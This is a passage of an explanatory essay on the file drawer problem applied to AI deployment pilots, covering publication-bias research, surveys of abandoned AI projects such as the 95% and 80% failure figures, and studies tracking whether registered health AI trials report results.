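# The file drawer problem for failed AI deployment pilots

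## What the file drawer problem is and how it applies to AI pilots

The file drawer problem is the distortion that results when people run many studies and report mainly the ones that worked. The name comes from psychology in the late 1970s and refers to researchers filing away experiments that found nothing. Organisations that test AI systems can do the same. A hospital tests software that drafts discharge letters, or a town council tests a chatbot for housing enquiries, and after a few months the managers keep it or drop it. If managers who keep a system talk about it more than managers who drop one, people who learn about AI from public accounts will overestimate how often it works.

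### Sterling, Rosenthal and the fail-safe N

Sterling (1959) described the problem before it had a name. In *Publication Decisions and their Possible Effects on Inferences*, he saw evidence that in fields which rely on significance tests, studies without a significant result were not published. By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one like it less than one time in twenty. Suppose a treatment does nothing and twenty teams test it independently. On average, one team will get a significant result by luck. That team publishes and the other nineteen do not. Researchers in these fields seldom repeated a published experiment, so the error would stand. Sterling thought such a literature might consist "in substantial part of false conclusions".

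The pattern has lasted. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a comparison in which 96% of ordinary psychology papers reported a positive result, against 44% of Registered Reports, which journals guarantee to publish whatever the outcome. Some of that gap may come from researchers choosing Registered Reports for riskier ideas, but the gap is very large.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem in *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (1979). He described an extreme case in which journals contain the 5% of studies that were significant by chance, and file drawers contain the other 95%. He also proposed a way to judge whether a body of published research would hold up if the unpublished studies were counted. His measure, which became known as the fail-safe N, is the number of unpublished studies, showing no effect on average, that would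 bring the combined results down to the edge of significance. A large number seemed reassuring. For 345 studies of how one person's expectations influence another's behaviour, Rosenthal and his colleague Donald Rubin calculated a fail-safe N of 65,122, and they thought it unlikely that so many unpublished studies existed.

The reassurance was false because the calculation treats the drawer as an unbiased sample with an average effect of zero, as the NASA scientist Jeffrey Scargle explained in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* (1999). If publication has removed the highest scores, the average of the rest is below zero. The shift is small for each study (about 0.11 of a standard unit in Rosenthal's extreme case), but it adds up over the whole drawer. In *A Generalized Publication Bias Model*, Schonemann and Scargle (2008) retell a simpler objection that Richard Darlington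 made in 1980. If no effect exists and the 345 published studies are the 5% that reached significance by chance, then researchers ran 6,900 studies. The drawer holds the other 6,555, about a tenth of the number that was supposed to be safe. *Psychological Bulletin*, which had printed Rosenthal's paper, rejected Darlington's manuscript and later a second one that made much the same criticism.

The file drawer of unpublished AI pilots does not have to be enormous to mislead. In Scargle's illustration, the drawer is exactly as big as the published set, with every score reversed in sign, so the two cancel completely.

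### Pilots, failures and denominators

A pilot is a limited trial of an AI system in real work that helps an organisation decide whether to adopt the system more widely. A failed pilot showed no benefit, caused or nearly caused harm, or ended before wider use. The file drawer is the set of completed trials whose results never became public. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when what a result shows affects its chance of becoming public.

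A null result is one that does not show a statistically significant effect. A negative result is either a null result or one showing that the system made things worse. Neither proves that the system is useless, since a pilot with twenty users can easily miss a real benefit.

A failure rate also needs a denominator, which is the total number of trials or uses, whether or not they were reported. Five failed chatbots would be most of six pilots but less than 0.1% of six thousand. Scargle recounts an ancient example in which Greek sailors who had survived shipwreck hung portraits of themselves in a temple on Samothrace to thank the god of the sea. When someone offered the portraits as proof that the gods intervene, Diagoras of Melos asked where the portraits of the drowned were.

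The definition of a failed pilot covers three different events, which are not equally likely to become public. A pilot that shows no benefit injures no one, gives reporters no story, and loses the interest of its staff. Its result is also hard to interpret. Lee distinguishes between sound experiments that find nothing, badly run experiments, and cases where nobody can tell which it was. Many AI pilots probably belong in the last group, because a tool that staff never learned to use produces the same flat figures as a tool that does not work.

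Harm is different because someone outside the organisation, such as a patient, a customer or a court, may know about it and can make it public even if managers object. A near miss has no outside witness, and a nurse who catches a wrong dose before it reaches the ward may be the only person who knows. As a result, the events that would teach the most about preventing harm can be the hardest to see from outside.

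An organisation can admit with little embarrassment that it dropped a pilot over cost or a change of strategy. That reason reveals little about how well the system performed, and "budget" is a convenient explanation when the tool also did badly. Counts of abandoned projects therefore don't show how many systems performed badly. This limitation applies to the S&P Global survey cited in *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026), in which the share of companies abandoning most of their AI initiatives rose from 17% to 42% in one year.

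### Where a failure gets lost

Scargle counts fourteen steps between starting a study and another researcher using its data, and points out that people make decisions at every step, so the study's result can influence each decision. An AI pilot has fewer steps, but it can drop out of the record at five or more of them.

The earliest loss happens when nobody measures the outcome. A team switches a tool on, asks the staff six weeks later whether they like it, and lets the licence lapse. Disclosure rules can't help in this case because there is no result to disclose. Measuring only part of the outcome causes a similar problem. *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims* (Eichler, 2026) reports on a briefing by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that most studies of AI productivity in the public sector look narrowly at savings in time or cost. A pilot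 that measures how fast clerks finish letters but doesn't count the mistakes in them can record a success while the letters get worse.

A team may also measure the outcome and write nothing. The best evidence comes from *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014), which followed 221 survey experiments run through a single American research programme, so the total number of studies was known. About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with 20% of those with null results. The gap arose mainly because researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, rather than because editors rejected them. Among the studies that were written up, the strength of the result made no significant difference to publication. Of 26 researchers who explained in some detail why they had written nothing, 15 believed that a null result could not be published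 and nine had moved on to other work. The other two had later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

Many pilot write-ups go to a steering committee and no further. *Finding the Missing Science* (Cooper, DeNeve and Charlton, 1997) traced 159 studies that a university psychology department had approved. Researchers wrote some kind of summary for 105 of them but prepared only 55 for publication. The most common reason they gave for leaving the other 50 was that they had never aimed to publish. This is normal for a company pilot, where the report is written to help someone decide about a contract. Innocent reasons like this did not rule out selection by result, though, since the same researchers submitted 74% of their significant results for publication and 4% of the rest.

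A failure can be published and still be hard to recognise. *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (2026) covers 147 published pilot and feasibility trials in hip and knee surgery. Such trials are meant to find out whether a larger trial is practicable, but 82% of the reports stressed the treatment's benefits, and 27% presented non-significant or unworkable results as effective. Overstatement is also common in AI research. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* (2023), a systematic review of 62 papers, found overly strong or leading words in 56% of them. In a 2016 post on the blog Data Colada, Uri Simonsohn distinguished the file drawer, where whole studies go missing, from p-hacking, where a researcher publishes the study but leaves out the analyses that failed. A pilot report that mentions only the two measures that improved,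 out of eight tracked, is closer to p-hacking, and an outside reader has no way to notice the omission.

Finally, the result may come too late to be useful. Most registered health AI studies report no results within three years, and by then other hospitals may have bought the model and the vendor may have replaced it.

### A hundred pilots

Suppose organisations run 100 pilots. In 40 of them the AI system raises output by 10%, and in the other 60 it changes nothing, so the true success rate is 40% and the average gain is 4%. If 20 of the 40 successes and 5 of the 60 failures become public, readers see a success rate of 80% and an average gain of 8%. Both figures are twice the true ones, even if all 25 reports are accurate.

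Unequal reporting of successes and failures distorts the apparent success rate more than a low overall reporting rate does. In this example, successes are six times as likely as failures to become public, so the true odds of success, 40 to 60, become 240 to 60, or four to one, among the published pilots. If organisations published half of their successes and half of their failures, readers would see 50 pilots and the correct success rate of 40%. The table applies some rates from academic research to the same 100 pilots. Nobody knows the corresponding rates for AI pilots, so the last two rows only show how much plausible rates can change the apparent success rate.

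| Chance of becoming public | Successes | Failures | Pilots readers see | Apparent success rate | Apparent average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 50% | 50% | 50 | 40% | 4% |
| The example above | 50% | 8.3% | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Publication rates in Franco and colleagues | 60% | 20% | 36 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Submission rates in Cooper and colleagues | 74% | 4% | 32 | 92% | 9.2% |

Readers who knew only that 100 pilots had taken place could work out that 75 were missing, and that the true success rate lay somewhere between 20% (if all the missing ones failed) and 95% (if they all succeeded). The range is wide, but knowing it would stop readers from taking 80% as an estimate. This is the case for a trial registry, a public list in which organisations enter trials before they start, so that others can notice when results don't appear.

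The nearest real counterpart to this example comes from government and doesn't involve AI. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that test whether small changes to official letters and emails lead more people to, for example, re-enrol in a savings plan. The units had run 165 trials, 87% of which had never appeared in an academic publication or working paper. Across the 126 trials that allowed a fair comparison, nudges raised the share of people who did what the message asked by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average increase in trials from academic journals was 8.7 points.

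The file drawer explains only part of that gap. The academic trials also relied more on in-person contact. In the 2022 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The typical academic trial had 484 people in each treatment group and could reliably detect only an effect of 6.3 points or more, so the results that reached significance tended to be large, some of them by luck. The distortion also affected people's expectations. Forecasters' median prediction of the units' average effect was 4 points, while people who worked on nudges themselves predicted 1.95.

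### How company pilots differ from academic studies

The nudge units entered every trial in an internal registry, whatever the outcome. A company that pilots an AI system generally does not have to register the pilot anywhere. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) points out that even in AI research, conferences and journals do not require authors to register experiments in advance, and negative results are seldom published.

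Academics need publications, so they have some reason to write up even a disappointing study, though a much stronger one to write up a success. A company doesn't need to publish either, and may prefer to hide a success from its competitors. If companies disclosed successes and failures equally rarely, the public would know little about AI pilots but wouldn't be misled about them.

Vendors are one reason to doubt that successful and failed pilots go unreported equally often. A vendor benefits from publicity about a customer's success but not from news that another customer cancelled. It may also have paid for the evaluation. Digital Watch, in *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny*, reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that AI companies which fund studies, provide tools or publish their own reports can influence what researchers study and how they present it. Public bodies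 show a similar bias, even though they have no product to sell. The OECD, in *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government*, acknowledges that its collection of government AI projects is weighted towards implemented ones, partly because more public information exists about them and governments are somewhat more likely to report them.

Company pilots also often lack a comparison group, meaning similar staff who do the same work over the same weeks without the tool. The 126 nudge trials behind the 1.4-point average all had one. Without a comparison group, a rise in output may come from the training that came with the tool, from a quiet season, or from choosing keen volunteers as the first users. In practice, some of the 40 pilots counted as successes in the example of 100 might therefore be unrecognised failures, and publishing all 100 reports would not correct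 the count.

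## Surveys of how many AI pilots are abandoned

Companies don't have to register their AI pilots, so researchers who want to know how many fail usually ask managers. The best-known estimates range from about 40% to 95%. Much of the spread arises because researchers counted different things (companies, projects or tools) and defined failure differently (as cancellation, delay or lack of profit).

### S&P Global's question about proofs of concept

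The closest thing to a count of abandoned pilots is a survey by the financial data company S&P Global. *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports an online survey of 1,006 people, conducted in October and November 2024. Respondents estimated what percentage of their organisation's AI proofs of concept (small trials of whether an idea works) were "abandoned before production", meaning before routine use. The average answer was 46%. The share of companies abandoning most of their projects was 42%, up from 17% in a survey of 1,001 people a year earlier. A shorter summary (S&P Global, 2025) describes the respondents as mid-level and senior IT and business staff in North America and Europe, and adds that abandonment had previously been falling.

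The rise from 17% to 42% is far too large to be sampling error, which S&P puts at plus or minus three percentage points. But it may exaggerate how much the typical company changed, because the figures count only companies that abandoned more than half of their projects. If many companies went from abandoning 45% of their projects to abandoning 55%, the share abandoning most of them would jump.

S&P's 46% is an average across companies, so a company with two projects counts as much as a company with a hundred. If one company drops one project out of two and another drops 90 out of 100, the average of their answers is 70%, but 89% of the projects were dropped. S&P also asked only people whose organisations had AI in production or in proof of concept, which leaves out any company that tried AI and gave it up altogether.

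S&P's analysts asked about AI projects of every kind, and the question did not cover why the projects ended. They still call the result a failure rate and blame the rush to adopt generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code.

### Agents and profits in the 2026 surveys

By 2026 consultancies were also asking about AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. KPMG surveyed 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries in April and May, according to PPC Land (2026), a trade news site for online advertising. KPMG asked whether their organisations had questioned, delayed or scaled back agents because the expected costs had begun to outweigh the value. The headline figure of nearly half combines the 24% who said they had narrowed a deployment with the 25% who said they had delayed or paused one. Another 22% had questioned the decision but changed nothing, 24%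 thought costs and value were still in line, and 5% had not deployed agents.

Those five answers add up to 100%, and none of them is that the organisation had cancelled its agents. The question also names cost as the reason, so a company that stopped an agent because it gave customers wrong answers had no obvious answer to choose. KPMG doesn't read the result as a loss of confidence, and 79% of the leaders said AI would remain a top investment priority even in a recession. Only 35% described the running costs of their AI systems as fully visible, so many were judging those costs with incomplete information.

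*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), McKinsey's annual survey of AI use and profit, reports answers from 1,719 people in May and June. Only 37% said that AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and tax, about the same share as a year before. One in five said that running costs had led their organisation to limit its use of AI. The other 63% cannot all be counted as failures, because some saw savings or extra sales in particular departments.

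McKinsey's figures on companies' progress with AI also don't include how many pilots they dropped. Among organisations using AI, 44% were scaling it up and 34% were piloting it. A company that had dropped three pilots and begun a fourth would count only as piloting.

PPC Land also cites the research firm Gartner, which in June 2025 predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of AI agent projects by the end of 2027. This is a forecast, and managers' forecasts about AI have been poor. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had.

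### The 95% figure in *The GenAI Divide*

In August 2025 investors sold shares in several large technology companies, partly in response to news that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), produced in July by Project NANDA, an MIT Media Lab group that develops software for networks of AI agents. The group's researchers interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects.

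The 95% is what remains after subtracting 5%, which Challapally and colleagues describe variously as the share of organisations getting any return, the share of pilots "extracting millions in value", and the share of custom tools that reach production. In the chart behind the figure, 60% of organisations had investigated a task-specific AI tool, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had successfully implemented one. So of every 95 organisations counted as failing, 40 had never investigated such a tool, 40 had investigated one but run no pilot, and only 15 had run a pilot without success. Rob Wiblin, in an April 2026 video for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, compared the headline to saying that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages when 80% of them have never been on a date. The same chart shows 40% of organisations successfully using general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, which is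 hard to reconcile with the claim that 95% are getting "zero return".

A quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, which Wiblin thinks is impressive. But the success rate per pilot could be well below 25%, because an organisation that ran ten pilots and got one into use counts as a success.

The numbers are also very small. If the chart is based on the 52 interviewed organisations, as its notes suggest, about ten of them ran pilots and two or three succeeded. For three successes out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 7% to 65%. No whole number of organisations out of 52 rounds to 5%, since two would be 4% and three would be 6%.

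It is also unclear what counted as success. According to the text beneath the chart, a tool succeeded if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. According to the appendix, it succeeded if it went beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance targets. A tool that was in daily use and met its targets, but whose effect nobody had remarked on, would count as a success only under the appendix definition.

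Challapally and colleagues also write that about 67% of tools developed with outside partners reached deployment, compared with about 33% of tools built in-house. If those are success rates, the overall rate should be at least 33%, unless deployment was a much easier test than success. But a table in the same document labels almost identical figures as percentages of deployments, which would mean they aren't success rates.

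Challapally and colleagues may have better data than they published. Their interview guide includes questions about how many generative AI pilots executives had launched since January 2024 and how many now ran at scale. The answers would give a rate per pilot, but the group published no such counts. Wiblin complains that outsiders couldn't even check the report when the story spread, because the link led to a form with fields for personal details and the reader's reasons for being interested in the group. He also objects that all four authors worked on AI agents and recommended agents, including NANDA's own system, as the remedy. In *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Kahn (2025) raises the same possible motive but sees no sign that the group skewed its results.

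The 300 public projects, like the OECD's collection of government AI projects, probably include too many successes. But researchers could also undercount successes, because they have to guess the outcome when a company announces a launch and never mentions the project again. The notes to the chart attribute its figures to interviews, so the announcements may not have affected the 5% at all. The collection can't help measure the file drawer, because it contains only projects that companies disclosed.

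Kahn's *Fortune* article also contains the kind of errors that make these figures hard to trace. It misstates NANDA's sample as 150 executives and 350 employees, and it applies S&P's 42% to generative AI pilots, when that figure is the share of companies that abandon most of their projects.

### The 80% figure and RAND

People who say that 80% of AI projects fail often cite RAND, an American research institute, which repeated the figure but did not measure it. For its 2024 report, *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers about why projects go wrong. The chapters cover causes such as poor leadership, bad data and weak infrastructure, but none covers how often projects fail. *AI Apocalypse*, an online article about the report, quotes the sentence that made the number famous, which begins "By some estimates". The interviews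 could not have produced a failure rate, because RAND chose people for their experience instead of sampling projects.

Only some news reports kept the qualification. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* correctly attributes the figure to research that RAND had cited, but changes "more than 80 percent" to "as many as 80%". Tom's Hardware's *Research shows more than 80% of AI projects fail* instead credits the figure to RAND's own research. It also compares AI projects with technology start-ups, whereas RAND compared them with ordinary corporate IT projects.

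Two years earlier, Kahn (2022) gave similar numbers in *Want your company’s A.I. project to succeed?*, citing unnamed recent surveys in which business leaders put the failure rate between 83% and 92%. The article profiled the chief executive of Aible, a company that sells AI software and promised customers a benefit within 30 days or no charge. A high failure rate for other projects helps a company like that market its software.

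### Why abandonment is not the same as failure

A survey's failure rate can depend heavily on how failure is defined. The Standish Group's *Chaos* (1995), a survey of ordinary software projects, classed 16.2% as successful, 31.1% as cancelled, and 52.7% as in use but late, over budget and less capable than planned. The failure rate is 31% if only the cancelled projects count as failures and 84% if the third group counts too.

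Surveys of AI projects have the same difficulty, because a company may drop a system that worked. Some of the AI uses that US federal agencies list as retired may also have worked. In Packt's *Why AI projects fail*, a data scientist at a drug company points out that more than 80% of vaccines fail in development and nobody complains, because that is how science works. A cheap pilot is useful if it stops a company from buying a useless system.

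Companies also drop some tools because they have a better option. One manager at a manufacturer told S&P Global that paid AI products offered little benefit over a free one such as ChatGPT. A company that dropped a paid tool for that reason would add to the abandonment rate even though its staff still used AI.

Conversely, a system can bring little benefit and stay in use. S&P Global found that 46% of organisations using generative AI saw no "strong positive impact" on any of seven business objectives (the match with the 46% of abandoned projects is a coincidence). In KPMG's survey, 76% of leaders said AI was delivering meaningful value, but only 7% said their organisation had reached an established return on its investment. Abandonment rates do not count disappointing systems that stay in use or systems that cause harm after the pilot ends.

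### What managers reveal in confidence

Managers speak more freely when they won't be named. S&P Global identifies the people it quotes only by details such as job, industry and company size, and Challapally and colleagues removed company names, partly to comply with the companies' disclosure policies. One chief information officer told them that perhaps one or two of the dozens of AI products demonstrated to the company that year were useful. Such remarks and S&P's figures are together good evidence that companies often drop pilots and that people inside them know it.

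Even with anonymity, executives were reluctant to tell Challapally and colleagues how many jobs AI had replaced. Managers can also report only the projects they know about. PPC Land mentions an audit by the software company Dataiku, which found more than 400 AI agents at a client whose chief information officer had expected about 40. S&P's question began "To the best of your knowledge", and respondents at large companies may know about only a small share of the projects.

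Because the surveys are anonymous, they also leave out which products failed, the information another buyer would most want. A hospital that learns that companies drop 46% of their proofs of concept still can't tell whether the discharge-letter software it is about to test has already failed at other hospitals.

These surveys don't show whether anyone published the pilots' results. None of the 29 questions in the interview guides in *The GenAI Divide* is about whether a pilot's results became public or whether the system hurt anyone. S&P found that respondents with above-average abandonment were 77% more likely to name reputational damage as a concern. That concern would give them a motive to keep quiet, but it doesn't show that any damage occurred. A July 2026 survey by the security company DigiCert, which PPC Land also cites, found that 78% of organisations had experienced an AI-related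 security incident or vulnerability. This is closer to a measure of harm, but a vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker might never use, so the figure can't be read as a rate of harm.

### How large the file drawer might be

The surveys alone can't establish the size of the file drawer. Even with 46% of projects abandoned, the drawer could be empty, if companies published every result, or could hold every completed trial, if they published none. Any estimate between those extremes requires assumptions.

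Suppose that companies run 100 proofs of concept and abandon 46. This assumes that S&P's average across companies also holds for projects, that managers' guesses are about right, and that every project ran long enough to produce a result. The weakest assumption is how often results become public, because the surveys didn't measure it. Two pairs of rates in the table come from academic research, with abandoned projects treated like null results and continued projects like significant ones. The other two pairs are invented to represent companies that seldom publish.

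| Source of the rates | Abandoned projects made public | Continued projects made public | Trials in the drawer, out of 100 | Abandoned share of public trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication rates in Franco and colleagues | 20% | 60% | 58 | 22% |
| Submission rates in Cooper and colleagues | 4% | 74% | 58 | 4% |
| Invented: little published, mostly successes | 1% | 10% | 94 | 8% |
| Invented: little published, no selection | 5% | 5% | 95 | 46% |

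Both pairs of academic rates leave 58 trials unpublished, but abandoned projects make up 22% of the public record under one pair and 4% under the other. The row of the table with the most unpublished trials shows no distortion, because companies in that row publish both kinds of result at the same rate.

The estimate also assumes that every trial produced a result. If half of the 46 abandoned projects stopped before anyone had measured anything, only 77 completed trials remain. At Franco and colleagues' rates, the file drawer would hold 40 of them.

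Even if each company ran only a few trials, many abandoned projects would stay out of public view. If S&P's 1,006 respondents all worked for different companies, and each company had run just two proofs of concept, those companies would have abandoned about 925 projects. If 20% of those became public, about 740 would remain unpublished. Challapally and colleagues already asked how many pilots each organisation had launched. Also asking how many of the results outsiders could read would allow measured rates to replace the borrowed ones.

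## Studies that follow registered trials to see which report results

Researchers have measured how often results become public for academic studies and some government trials, but surveys of managers have not measured this for AI pilots. The researchers start with a list of trials made before anyone knew the results, such as a trial registry or a funder's record of grants. Then they search for each trial's results and count how many they find. Because the list includes trials that nobody heard about again, they know the total number of trials, and they count those whose results they can't find as the file drawer. Researchers who use funnel plots or other statistical tests have to infer the missing trials from the published ones.

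To find out whether failures go unpublished more often than successes, researchers also need to know how the unpublished trials turned out. They can ask the people who ran the trials, read internal records or estimate the results statistically.

Studies that follow registered trials miss the ones that were never registered. Abrams, Libgober and List report in *Research Registries* that more than 90% of randomised trials in economics (trials that assign people to groups by chance) never enter a registry, and that only half of those that do are registered before the intervention begins. A team that registers late may already know how its trial is going. Researchers who register are also probably better than average at reporting their results. Both problems lead these studies to underestimate the file drawer problem.

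### How many health AI studies report results

Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025), in *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care*, applied this method to ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry where researchers can also post summary results. They selected the 842 studies that started and finished between 2010 and 2023 and had AI-related terms in their entries. They then searched PubMed and Scopus, two large indexes of journal articles, for each study's registration number.

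Of the 842 studies, 316 finished before 2021 and so had at least three years to report. Within three years of finishing, 22 of them (7.0%) had posted results on the registry and 52 (16.5%) had published in a journal. Nine had done both, so 65 studies (20.6%) had disclosed results and 251 had not.

The rate was higher for stronger designs. It was 30.1% for the 136 trials in which researchers assigned an intervention, and 36.5% for the 74 of those that were randomised. It was 13% for the other 180 studies, in which researchers only observed what happened. Someone looking for results three years on would have found them for only 27 of the 74 randomised trials.

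The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had authority over 59 of the 842 studies, and these reported results more often than the rest. Researchers posted results on the registry for 23.7% of them, compared with 4.1% of the others, and published results in journals for 23.7%, compared with 13.2%. A legal duty to post results may explain some of the difference on the registry, but it wouldn't explain the difference in journals. These rates include studies that had finished less than three years earlier, so they understate how many will eventually report.

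Publication rates differed little by type of sponsor. Companies published 13.7% of their studies within three years, universities 15.1% and hospitals 12.4%. Rates of posting results on the registry differed more. Hospitals posted results for only four of their 340 studies (1.2%), while companies posted results for 6.8% and universities for 8.5%. A company that wants to keep a pilot private can leave it off the registry, so these figures don't show that companies are as open as universities about AI in general.

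Medical research had unpublished results long before AI, so some of the missing results reflect an older problem. Maru and colleagues compared the 30.1% reporting rate for AI trials with rates from earlier research. Those rates were 60.7% within two years for cancer trials, 46.3% within 30 months for trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health, and 35.9% within two years for trials at American academic medical centres. AI trials had a lower rate than all three groups despite having more time to report. But trials approved at one Spanish hospital had a three-year rate of 31%, almost the same as for AI trials. AI studies may also be catching up, since the share published within three years rose from 9% of those finished in 2018 to 22% of those finished in 2020.

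The true disclosure rate is probably somewhat above 20.6%. A search by registration number misses any paper that leaves the number out of its abstract, and Maru and colleagues counted only papers that also mentioned AI in fields such as the title or abstract. They also checked for preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and found only eight studies with a preprint and no other disclosure. But that check also relied on registration numbers, which AI researchers may not think to include when they post a quick preprint.

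A more serious limit is that Maru and colleagues did not know what the missing studies had found. Even if all 27 randomised trials with public results had favoured the AI system, the true share of favourable trials could be anything from 36% (if the other 47 all failed) to 100%. The search terms also picked up studies that used AI only to analyse data, so not every study tested an AI tool.

The 842 studies also exclude trials that stopped early, the registry's closest equivalent to dropped pilots. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Trial Factors Associated With Completion of Clinical Trials Evaluating AI*, found 51 of these among 536 registered trials of AI tools. Research teams cited poor interim results for only three, administrative problems (mostly logistics and funding) for 22, and low recruitment for 13. If these reasons are accurate, registered AI trials seldom stop because the AI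 performs badly. But the teams supplied the reasons themselves, and a hospital could cite lack of funding to avoid reporting that a tool failed, just as a company could cite its budget.

### Whether null results go missing more often

To learn whether results affect reporting, researchers need a list of trials whose results they can find even if unpublished. Franco and colleagues used the archive of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), an American programme that runs survey experiments for researchers chosen by competition. They searched online for a paper from each experiment, then emailed the researchers behind more than 100 experiments for which they found nothing, asking what had happened and what the results were.

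Among the TESS experiments, 60% of those with strong results were published, compared with about half of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results. Null results made up 22% of all the experiments but less than 10% of the published ones. Poor quality is an unlikely explanation, because reviewers had approved every proposal and TESS required samples large enough to detect the expected effect.

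The bias has since shrunk. Moniz, Druckman and Freese studied later projects from the same programme in *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), and gave the detailed figures in an earlier version, *Knowledge Production Processes* (2023). They surveyed people who had applied to TESS between October 2012 and January 2018, and 107 of the replies concerned experiments that TESS had run. Researchers had published 75% of the experiments with a significant main result and 46% of the others, a gap of about 30 percentage points, compared with about 40 in the earlier decade. The share of null results that nobody wrote up fell from 65% to 28%.

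Some of this improvement may come from a change in definitions. Franco and colleagues put mixed results in a separate category, while Moniz and colleagues asked only whether the main hypothesis had reached significance. An experiment that failed on its main hypothesis but succeeded on others could count as mixed in the earlier study and null in the later one. Since mixed results were more likely to be published than pure nulls, counting some of them as null would raise the apparent publication rate for nulls. The change in definitions probably wouldn't account for the whole fall in unwritten results, which was very large.

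Researchers may be too pessimistic about journals, and some may have given up on papers that a journal would have taken. Journals eventually accepted 82% of the submitted TESS papers with significant results and 81% of those without. However, the null results that researchers submitted may have been the most interesting ones, so the rest might not have done as well.

Moniz and colleagues also heard from applicants whom TESS had turned down but who ran their studies anyway, usually with much cheaper samples recruited online. These applicants left 41% of their null results unwritten, compared with 28% in the funded group. The difference could be due to chance, but it is plausible that people abandon a disappointing result more easily when the study cost them little. Many AI pilots need only a few licences and some staff time.

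Bergman and Chowanajin (2026), in *Characterizing the File Drawer*, found a much weaker bias. They collected 82 randomised trials of programmes that contact parents by text message, call or app notification to help their children at school. For 24 of the trials, they found a registration, grant record or other evidence of a plan, but no paper or report. They didn't know the results of these 24, but 21 had a stated sample size, which indicates roughly how precise the result would have been.

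From this they built a statistical model with two unknown probabilities, the chance that a team writes up a significant result and the chance that it writes up an insignificant one. For a trial of a given size, the model gives the probability of a significant result, and therefore the probability that the trial would go unwritten. Bergman and Chowanajin found the values that best fit both the 58 written trials and the 24 unwritten ones. For effects on test scores, the outcome with the most data, they estimated that teams write up 87% of significant results and 75% of insignificant ones. For school attendance, the estimates were 99% and 74%, based on fewer trials.

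These estimates suggest that the file drawer makes the programmes look somewhat better than they are but does not hide a general failure. The average effect remained positive after correction, at 0.05 standard deviations for test scores. In the model, the average result of trials that were never written up was only 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations below that of trials that were.

AI pilots may not look as good, for two reasons. First, Bergman and Chowanajin built their list partly from papers, so trials that were written up had more ways of getting onto it than trials that weren't, and the real write-up rates may be lower. Second, their model assumes that researchers are as likely to write up a significant harm as a significant benefit. That may be reasonable for text messages to parents, but it is doubtful for a company whose AI system made its service worse, and a model with this assumption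 could miss many harmful results that were never written up.

### Results missing from studies that did produce a paper

A study published in a journal can leave out most of what its authors set out to test. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) measured this for economics in *Beyond Publication Bias*. They took 318 randomised trials entered in the American Economic Association's registry between 2015 and 2017 and split them into more than 5,000 hypotheses, such as "the training raises women's income". Eight to nine years after registration, the average study had public results for 42% of its hypotheses. Of those results, 64% were null.

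About four in five of the studies had led to a paper, and the average paper covered only 52% of the registered hypotheses. If every study counts equally, studies with a paper therefore account for about two thirds of the missing results, which a count of papers would not detect. The 42% fell to 24% when Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues counted only results that appeared in the main text and tested the hypothesis as registered.

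A published report on an AI pilot may answer few of the questions the pilot started with. For example, a hospital could register a trial of note-taking software with hypotheses about time saved, errors, staff stress and patient complaints. If it then published a paper only on time saved, it would still count as having disclosed its results.

Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues then ran an experiment on the researchers to find out what kept them from reporting results. One group received an email encouraging them to report missing results, with a blank form. Another received a form already filled in with their own hypotheses and the closest matching results the team could find, so that the gaps were obvious. A third group received the filled-in form and an offer of 30 hours of a research assistant's time or $1,500. A control group received nothing.

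The blank form had no effect on how many results were available. The filled-in form raised availability by about six percentage points, and the offer of help did not raise it further. Six research teams used an assistant, and none pursued the money offered. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues report that researchers who received the filled-in form supplied 10% of the missing results and explained that another 16% were missing because the intervention or the data collection had never happened.

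The 10% figure overstates how much was secret. Of the 221 results that became available, 56% had been public but hard to find, and the team had found another 19% earlier but judged that they didn't match the hypothesis. Only the remaining quarter were new. Someone searching for evidence on an AI tool could have the same trouble, because a result in the appendix of a long evaluation report is public but easy to miss.

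Researchers explained that many missing results did not exist because a partner had pulled out or nobody had collected the data. Others had the data but hadn't analysed it after eight years, or thought they had too few participants to learn anything. AI pilots probably fail to produce results for the same reasons. A registry that let teams record "we never measured this" would at least separate results that were never measured from those that someone chose to withhold.

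### Trials run by organisations for their own use

The closest parallel to an organisation's pilots is the trials run by the two nudge units that DellaVigna and Linos studied. Like pilots, these trials were meant to help an agency decide whether something new, in this case a letter, postcard or email, was worth adopting. The Office of Evaluation Sciences worked with federal agencies, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team worked mostly with city governments.

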